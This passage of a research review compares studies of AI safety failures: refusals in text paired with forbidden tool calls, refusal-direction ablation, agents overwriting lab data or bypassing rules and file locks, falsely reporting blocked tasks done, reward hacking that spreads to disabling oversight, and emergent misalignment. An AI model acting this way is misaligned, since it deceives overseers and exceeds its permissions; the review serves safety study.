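Other work confirms that the choice of scorer affects scores but does not show how much it affects correlations. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the model under test, the model playing the user and the model judging in a set of Norwegian safety conversations. The model under test had the largest effect on scores (0.52 out of a maximum of 1), followed by the simulated user (0.28) and the judge (0.25). They think much of the judge's effect was on the overall level of scores, which would not affect correlations, though they did not measure this separately.

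Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored the responses with all five benchmarks' methods. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for only eight of the 13 models, so they call the result suggestive. They also applied Campbell and Fiske's test, which checks whether the same harm correlates more strongly across benchmarks than different harms do within one benchmark. Only four of ten categories passed. Fraud and adult content did well on the test, but privacy did badly, perhaps because a scorer often cannot tell from the text who is allowed to see the information.

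The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found are open to the same doubt, because each corresponds exactly to a different scoring method. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor used language models as judges. The two on the contextual-harm factor used searches for set phrases. The two on the truthfulness factor used smaller trained models, one to classify responses and one to measure their similarity to reference answers. One of those two, Do-Not-Answer, consists of harmful requests, so it is odd that it falls on the same factor as TruthfulQA if that factor measures truthfulness. The factors may reflect real differences between models, but scoring all eight benchmarks by the same method would be a useful check.

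### Capability and developers

General capability can make scores on governance and content harms correlate, because a more capable model may be better both at recognising a dangerous request and at working out whose instructions to follow. *Safetywashing* (2024) found, across dozens of models, that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance available for 19 of their models. Capability could therefore account for about 52 percent of the factor's variance (0.72 squared).

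A partial correlation estimates what would remain between two behaviours, x and y, among models of equal capability, z:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

A typical behaviour in the study has a loading of about 0.78 on the general factor, which correlates at 0.72 with capability. If the general factor is the only link, two such behaviours correlate with each other at 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61, and each correlates with capability at 0.78 × 0.72 ≈ 0.56. The partial correlation between the two behaviours, controlling for capability, is then (0.61 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.43. This rough figure suggests that capability explains some of the general factor, but far from all of it.

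Differences in capability can also lower the correlation between benchmarks. In the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, more capable models tended to resist InjecAgent's attacks better. But they also completed more of any AgentHarm task they agreed to, which lowered their safety scores. These two effects alone could produce the negative correlation between the benchmarks, even if the two kinds of safety do not conflict. More capable models also do not always behave better. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety), although the correlation weakened to −0.16 in an expanded group of 40.

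The developer is another confounder. A company that spends heavily on safety is likely to train its models against dangerous requests, false statements and prompt injections, and those models will score well across safety tests. In Petrova and Burden's study, closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training by developers could have produced their general factor. Wang, Han and colleagues found large differences between developers even after adjusting for knowledge. On their measure, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks.

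Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from nine companies. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the sample is effectively smaller than 24. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used only five models to estimate how well a model's standing on some safety benchmarks would carry over to others. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is compatible with almost any view.

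If the two kinds of failure are correlated, a company choosing which model to buy can treat a good record on one as evidence of a good record on the other, whatever the cause, but an engineer deciding how to fix a model needs to know why they are correlated. Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one behaviour may transfer to others, but the same general factor would appear if well-funded developers had trained against every failure separately, without any transfer.

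## Whether refusing in words carries over to actions

Correlations across models can't show whether a model that refuses a request in words also refuses to act on it. Two models could rank in the same order on every benchmark even if both refuse in writing and make the forbidden tool call anyway. Several experiments in 2026 tested this directly by giving models harmful requests and the tools to carry them out.

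### Refusals that come with forbidden calls

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, all of which now have successors: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model played an assistant in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, it had four or five mock tools that returned invented personal data, and it received seven harmful requests. These included one from a supposed senior official, one that cited an invented emergency and one that simply asked for the restricted data.

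The researchers combined these requests with three system prompts (neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging), two wordings and three levels of enforcement, and ran each combination three times. With some harmless control requests added, this produced 17,420 usable runs.

For each run x, let F(x) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted. Let refusal(x) be true if the final reply contains a refusal, and pii(x) be true if it contains personal data. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the measures are:

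- Tool-call safety: TC(x) is true if F(x) = ∅
- Text safety: T(x) = refusal(x) ∧ ¬pii(x)
- Divergence: GAP(x) = T(x) ∧ ¬TC(x)
- Leak: LEAK(x) = pii(x) ∧ ¬TC(x)

A run counts as a GAP case if, for example, the model says it must follow data protection rules but has also queried the patient records. All six models produced such cases, even when the system prompt told them to check that every call was authorised. There were 219 cases under that prompt, about 5 percent of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs. Nearly half (108) were in the legal field, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often led models to refuse in writing.

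The share is much higher among runs in which the model refused. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3 percent). The figure was 7.2 percent for Claude and between 34.3 and 53.2 percent for the other four models. Anyone who monitored only GPT-5.2's replies would have judged all 266 runs safe.

The calls came before the final reply, though, so these models mostly did not announce a refusal and then act against it. A model might open a record, see what it contained and decline to pass it on. If the record was off limits, opening it is still a governance violation, but the refusal limits the damage.

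### What blocking changed

In a third of the runs, software checked permissions, blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. In another third, the software only recorded what the model did, and the remaining runs didn't use it. Under neutral prompts, blocking reduced leaks in all six models, with reductions ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them. The largest difference was 4.5 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches forbidden calls rather than changing how models behave.

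The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted the second half. A run counted as unsafe from the first forbidden attempt, and the model learned about the block only when that attempt failed. Each run also started afresh, so the model could not learn from earlier ones. The researchers leave the question of whether a block discourages further attempts to future work. They mention that some models stopped after a denial, while others tried different tools or reported success on tasks the software had blocked.

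Blocking probably also inflated the number of GAP cases. A model whose call fails will naturally write that it cannot provide the data. That reply counts as a refusal, and because the model also attempted a forbidden call, the run counts as a GAP case. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases across the three system prompts, and the researchers counted 511 in the two modes without blocking. The mode with blocking must therefore have produced about half of the cases from a third of the runs. The 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2 includes runs with blocking and may be too high for the same reason. But blocking cannot explain the 511 cases in the modes without it.

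### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* took the reply and the tool calls from the same run, so it can't show whether a model would have refused the request in an ordinary chat. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison using "matched triples", in which they put each request to a model in three ways: in a chat without tools, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. In one healthcare example, the user asks the model to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without submitting an access request.

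Their main measure is conditioned divergence. If R is the set of requests that a model refused in chat, the measure is the share of R that led to an unsafe call once tools were available:

D = |{t ∈ R : unsafe(t)}| / |R|

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289 under ordinary wording, so its D is 52 percent. D ranged from 10 to 29 percent for the other four models.

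These figures need a comparison, because D alone does not indicate whether refusing in chat makes any difference. The published rates are enough to work out how often each model made an unsafe call on the requests it had not refused:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
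| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In every model, a request refused in chat was less likely to lead to an unsafe tool call. The difference was large for Llama and small for Qwen. Refusal seems to carry over in part, a weaker conclusion than the *Mind the GAP* subtitle's claim that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls.

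Pressure from the user was not the main reason for the unsafe calls. The jailbreak-style wording raised divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models. A system prompt that reinforced safety reduced divergence in all five, from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma but only from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen.

In one transcript, Gemma was asked for a restricted legal file. It wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it, but the log contains a real call with the setting for privileged files switched on. Another study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), found similar cases in seven small open-weight models, which wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 percent of the calls they made on harmful requests.

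Gupta and colleagues changed the wording as well as the tools, because every prompt except the chat prompts names a tool. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these effects better. They kept each harmful request unchanged and added first a system prompt that encouraged tool use, then the tools with an instruction to answer in prose, and finally an instruction to act.

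Between the plain conversation and the last step, refusal fell in all eight open-weight models, by 15.5 points in Gemma 4 12B and 84.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The system prompt alone had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the fall, even though the model was supposed to answer in prose. Part of this effect came from a line in the system prompt about making tool calls. Without that line, the range was 23 to 62 percent. Some of the fall may come from the difference in scoring, because a language model judged the conversations while software searched for the relevant tool calls.

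Across the eight models, the refusal rate in conversation was a poor predictor of the refusal rate with tools, with a rank correlation of about +0.24. Wang, Han and colleagues found a higher correlation, +0.72, between resistance to jailbreaks in text and safety on AgentHarm. The two results may not conflict, because jailbreaks reveal larger differences between models. Seven of these eight refused at least 89 percent of requests in plain conversation, which left little difference to rank. Eight models are also too few to establish how well refusal in conversation predicts refusal with tools.

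### The refusal direction

A possible explanation is that giving a model tools weakens whatever makes it refuse. Researchers test this by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

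r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This difference, r, is the refusal direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then x · r̂ measures how far an activation x extends along that direction, and subtracting (x · r̂) r̂ from x removes that component. In 13 open-weight chat models, removing the component largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r to their activations made them refuse harmless requests. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

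*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later complicated this result. It reported different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and declining because a question is incomplete. But adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

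Gupta and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each of five models from the chat prompts and measured activation along it just before the model began its response. With tools present, activation fell in every model except Llama. Lower activation also predicted unsafe calls in all five, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run has lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

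To test whether the weaker refusal signal caused the unsafe calls or only predicted them, the researchers used activation patching. In runs with tools, they reset the activation along the refusal direction to its value for the matching chat prompt. If the weaker signal was the cause, restoring it should have prevented the unsafe calls.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Because the model made no call | Because it made a safe call |
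|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

After patching, most unsafe calls remained in four of the five models. Where patching helped, it mostly stopped the model from calling a tool at all, rather than leading it to make a safe call, such as opening a patient's record without the protected health information. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe.

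This may be because the direction is calculated to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so increasing it pushes the model towards declining the whole request. The direction is unlikely to encode the details needed to make a particular call acceptable, such as which field to leave out or whose approval is missing.

Increasing the activation further had the same limitation. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54 to 24 percent of harmful prompts, but it also cut tool use on harmless prompts from 66 to 48 percent. In Mistral, a mild setting cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent without reducing harmless tool use, but a stronger setting eliminated nearly all tool use, both unsafe and harmless.

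These may not have been good refusal directions. Removing the direction should reduce refusal, but in Qwen and Gemma it increased refusal. Only the direction for Command R passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to rule out directions with large side effects. Patching might have prevented more unsafe calls if the researchers had isolated refusal better.

### Recognising harm without refusing

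Rodríguez and colleagues asked whether models with tools fail to detect that a request is harmful. They calculated a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests in conversation, and it still distinguished the two when tools were present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91.

This harm direction is nearly the same as the refusal direction of Gupta and colleagues, since both are computed by subtracting the activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The findings are compatible because, if tools lower the activation for every request, harmful requests can still stand out from harmless ones while fewer of them reach the level at which the model refuses.

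The level of harm activation at which a model refuses also seems to change when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same activation along the harm direction and found that models refused fewer of them with tools. In all eight models, the activation at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools. The difference in refusal rates was greatest for the third of requests that registered as least harmful, where rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation.

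The refusals that remained with tools were easier to break than those in conversation. The researchers took requests that each model had refused both with and without tools, then ran an automated attack that repeatedly alters the prompt. Within 40 steps, the attack broke all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in conversation. The gap was much smaller for Ministral 3 8B, where the attack broke 100 percent of refusals with tools and 92 percent in conversation.

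This evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them small, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. Newer models usually reason before they act, which could either close the gap or give them more chances to justify making the tool call. *Mind the GAP* includes a Claude transcript that illustrates the second possibility. The model identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved not to bypass security, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if necessary, and in that run they did.

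### Models that rarely call tools

Under the neutral prompt, Claude looked far safer than the other models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, but mainly because it made no tool call in 74 percent of its runs:

| Model | Safe, all runs | No tool call | Safe, runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
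| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

The models' safe rates range from 21 to 80 percent across all runs, but only from 11 to 24 percent across runs with at least one tool call. The researchers infer that the models' safety reasoning is similarly limited once they start using tools.

This inference goes too far. Every request in the table was harmful, and in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was usually the right response. But the last column excludes the runs in which a model made no call. A fairer test would be whether a model avoids tools specifically on harmful requests or on all requests.

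In the data from Gupta and colleagues, Command R called a tool on 12 percent of harmful prompts and 42 percent of harmless ones, so it was generally reluctant to call tools but did distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen barely did, with rates of 61 and 66 percent. *Mind the GAP* reports an odd result for DeepSeek V3.2, whose safe rate rose from 21 to 50 percent under the prompt that encouraged tool use. The rate rose mainly because the model made fewer calls, and nobody has explained why it made fewer. A buyer who saw only the safe rate might conclude that encouraging an agent to use its tools makes it more careful.

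### Text or action, content or permission

These experiments compare text with tool calls, which is not the same as comparing content harms with governance violations. Either kind of failure can occur in either form, as the hospital assistant shows:

| | In text | In a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Governance violation | Gives medical advice that the hospital has forbidden | Opens another patient's record |
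| Content harm | Tells a patient the wrong dose | Enters the wrong dose in a permitted prescription order |

Testing whether refusal carries over means comparing what a model says with what it does for the same kind of violation. For example, when someone asks for a patient's full record without an access request, a model can refuse in writing but still commit a governance violation by making the tool call. Most requests in the first two studies were of this type, and they were harmful as well as forbidden. Rodríguez and colleagues took their requests from AgentHarm, where most tasks would be unacceptable even with permission, so their study mainly covers content harms.

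To test whether governance violations and content harms are separate problems, a study would have to compare the two within text or within tool calls, and none of the three studies does this. Their results are good evidence that developers should test tool calls directly and not rely on refusals in text, as Cartagena and Teixeira recommend. But we would expect the same results if governance violations and content harms were a single problem that training had addressed better in text than in tool calls.

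A better test would use a request that is harmless in itself but gives the agent an incentive to break a rule. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would then find nothing harmful in the request.

### Harmless tasks with a rule in the way

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, an early attempt at this. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent an ordinary task, some rules and a performance target it cannot honestly reach. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, because the other 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated those results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25.

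Every scenario has two versions. The mandated version orders the agent to reach the target, while the incentivised version only describes what depends on reaching it. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. No human checked the scores. In the paper's revised version from 2026, violation rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 percent, though all three now have successors.

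A direct order made only a modest difference. Of the model-scenario pairs, 109 ended in a violation in both the mandated and incentivised versions, 50 only in the mandated version, and 30 only in the incentivised one. The setting mattered more. In two scenarios with almost the same statistical task, agents manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal.

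When later asked to judge their own violations, the models labelled between 61 and 96 percent of them unethical, depending on the model. Newer models weren't reliably safer. Compared with their 2025 predecessors, five of nine model families had lower violation rates and four had higher ones. The clearest increases were in Grok, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent, and GPT, from 6.3 to 21.2 percent.

ODCV-Bench shows that harmless tasks can lead to serious failures, but those failures include both governance violations and content harms. A falsified laboratory result, for example, is a false output entered through a tool, and it would still be false if the agent had permission to edit the file. Several other scenarios also give the agent an incentive to invent data.

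The cleanest test so far is *Unfinished-Bench*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026). Its 97 scenarios take place in simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and working tools. In each one, the agent can't finish its task without changing something it must leave alone, such as a payment that still needs a second signature. Software checks whether the protected item changed, so nobody has to judge what the agent wrote.

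Lee and colleagues put the same rule in two places. In one version the user states it in the request, and in the other it appears only in an internal document that the task tells the agent to consult. They also ran each task with and without pressure to continue. Under pressure, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The average violation rates for 12 open-weight models were:

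| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to continue | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to continue | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke a rule stated in a document, the text of the rule had already appeared in a tool result 98.3 percent of the time. In 87 of 98 sampled runs of this kind, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. In one run, Gemma 4 12B noted that an emergency payment route was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used it to release a research grant that lacked a signature. When the user had stated the rule, the same model still had not broken it after all six reminders.

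Every task forced the agent to choose between the goal and the rule, with nobody to ask, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. *TACT-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents used a forbidden tool on legitimate customer requests, such as a valid refund. The rates were much lower, between 4.35 and 6.76 percent for three open-weight models and zero for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

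Closed-weight models have this problem too. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 110 benign workplace requests, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations on all five attempts in 72.7 percent of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.1 percent. The first two have since had successors. *BARC-Bench* kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so they are harder than ordinary office work. Here too, the agents usually found the relevant restriction, and the most common failure in all four was not applying an explicit rule they had found.

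Many of these violations were in what the agents wrote. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the reason out of a calendar that the whole company can read. When the request itself did not conflict with a rule, all four agents were more consistently safe when handling files than when communicating. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations on every attempt in 96.4 percent of the file tasks but only 65.6 percent of the communication tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but producing text is evidently not always safer than taking other actions.

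An explicit written rule helps some models comply, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), coding agents worked around a read-only lock on a file in 87 to 94 percent of cases, perhaps because they mistook the lock for a fault. After the researchers added an explicit written ban, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 cases. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents arrange care for patients, agents still breached permission in 29 percent of the runs in which they read the guidance on consent.

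### The same models on both tests

Three models appear in both the study by Rodríguez and colleagues and *Unfinished-Bench*, which allows a rough comparison between refusing harmful requests and following rules on harmless tasks. When given tools and told to act, gpt-oss-20b refused 79 percent of harmful requests, Gemma 4 12B 78 percent and Gemma 4 31B 67 percent, the three highest rates among the eight models. Yet all three were in the worse half in *Unfinished-Bench*, where each broke between 50 and 66 percent of the document rules even without pressure to continue.

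This result is some of the better evidence that the two problems are separate, because both tests involve tool calls and so the difference between text and action can't explain it. Gemma 4 31B broke 66.0 percent of the rules when they appeared in documents, but only 1.5 percent of the same rules when the user stated them. It could follow the rules, and seems to have given them too little weight when they came from somewhere other than the user. This weakens the objection that both problems come from a single weakness, which shows up first with rules in documents because they are harder to act on than obviously harmful requests.

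The comparison combines two studies with different settings, and it shows a dissociation in only one direction. A double dissociation would also need a model that follows the rules on harmless tasks but carries out harmful requests. GLM 5.3 would be a good candidate to test because it broke only 1.0 percent of the document rules under pressure.

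## Whether one cause inside the model can produce both

Three models refused most harmful requests yet broke at least half of the rules they found in documents, so a finished model can do well on one problem and badly on the other. The strongest evidence for a single problem comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to do a narrow task badly. The model often then behaves worse on subjects that the training never mentioned, which suggests that failures that look very different might have a common cause.

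### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

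The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original study found them 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used nearly the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This is close to one half of the two-way test, since it adds the missing permission and leaves the output nearly unchanged. If the misalignment spreads because of the missing permission and not the code, then training a model to disregard what users want can lead it to produce dangerous text, as the single-problem view predicts.

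The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Wrong answers in every subject caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

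Later work casts doubt on the original result. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. If anything, this reverses the original order. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that 4.5 to 5.9 percent of coherent responses were misaligned after training on harmless preference data. Rates of about 5 percent can therefore occur without malicious training data, though the much higher rates after training on bad advice are harder to dismiss.

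### Persona features

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters the model learned in pre-training. The model learns internal features that represent the many kinds of people who write or appear in its training text, including criminals and villains. On this account, bad examples strengthen a feature for a malicious character, which then shapes the model's answers on every subject.

To look for such features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the average activation of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and picked 1,000 candidates from those whose activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each candidate by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features stood out for causing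 misaligned but coherent answers. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, connected with attempts to jailbreak a model into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most 35 percent of the time in any of the four models. Steering with randomly chosen features, tested in three of the models, caused almost no misalignment, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction is not enough to produce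 the effect.

Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues had selected as promising caused misalignment, though. They also tried to trace the features back to their origin. The web documents that most activated the features contained recurring stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Apparently, a model has to be trained on answers given in character, not just on text about the character.

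If one feature causes many failures, one repair might fix them all. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed to find an almost immediate repair, but a difference in response length explained most of it. Once the lengths matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. This doesn't establish that the repair Wang and colleagues found had the same flaw, but a quick recovery on a few dozen questions is weak evidence that the cause is gone.

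### A subspace that was there before

Wang and colleagues found their features by studying models that were already misaligned, so the bad training might have created the features. Nadaf used an unaltered copy of Qwen2.5-14B to test whether the structure existed before such training.

Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including medicine and code, and reduced each domain's differences to a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by about half on average, whereas two random subspaces of this size in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would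 overlap by less than a thousandth.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

x′ = x − UUᵀx

which extends the removal of a single refusal direction to several directions at once. The opposite experiment added the subspace to the activations of the untouched model.

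| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Bad advice, random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Bad advice, shared subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| No bad training, shared subspace added in increasing doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because removing the subspace prevents misalignment and its presence produces it. But the evidence comes from one model, and removing the subspace also stopped that model from giving bad advice on the subject of its training data, which was the narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach. Nadaf could not tell whether the removal had eliminated a source of misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character.

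Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned cut misaligned answers by only 36 percent. The subspace seems to be necessary for misalignment to form under this kind of training, but it accounts for only part of the misalignment afterwards. A developer who finds that two failures share an origin may therefore still lack a single fix for both.

### False and dangerous answers

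A single rate of misaligned answers can hide which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separated eight of them. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse. If r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

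Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

In Ministral 3 14B, for example, the average rate of hallucination rose from about 31 to 81 percent, a shift of about 0.73. As a comparison, the researchers trained each model on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. These are the average shifts for five of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | After bad training | After good training |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
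| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 |

False and dangerous output rose together, even though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation between truthfulness and strictness about harmful requests across finished models. One principal component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in the shifts, though deception and help with weapons of mass destruction varied partly on their own.

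That component may be weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average before calculating it, so most of what remained was very large differences between models. Ministral changed a great deal on nearly everything and also lost general capability. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model, barely changed, perhaps because its unusual architecture limited what the fine-tuning could reach. If training affects some models more strongly than others, one large component will appear even when separate mechanisms produce each behaviour.

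A second reason to discount the rise in hallucination is that most of the 13 datasets consist of wrong answers or bad advice. Training a model to answer legal questions wrongly could make it answer history questions wrongly without giving it a new personality. The rise in dangerous content is more surprising and is better evidence for a shared cause.

Compliance learned on one category of harmful request also spreads to others. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, rewarded two open-weight models from 2024 for complying with harmful requests from a single category, then tested them on 16. Average compliance was about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was training on privacy violations, which spread less.

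The privacy exception is weak evidence that permission failures are separate from content harms, even though privacy is the category closest to permission. It is one exception in two small models without repeated training runs, and compliance did spread widely in the models trained on other categories.

The same study is more informative about false output. After the harmful training, both models claimed to have completed actions for which they had no tools, and they fabricated information about things that don't exist. On a test of such fabrication, the failure rate rose from 61 to 99 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16 to 97 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Kabir and Tiganj then rewarded the models for admitting when they could not do something. Fabrication fell to 79 percent in Qwen and 2 percent in Llama, but compliance with harmful requests, which the harmful training had also increased, hardly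 changed.

### From cheating to breaking other rules

None of the experiments so far starts from an agent that breaks a rule, but reward hacking comes closer. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. When the instructions forbid this, it is a governance violation, and often also a false output, because the agent presents the task as done.

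In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat in realistic coding environments also behaved badly elsewhere. Two of their tests bear directly on permissions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one as checking whether a model tries to disable oversight mechanisms, and the other as checking whether it tries to frame a human colleague to gain more power over company resources. Safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the model remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

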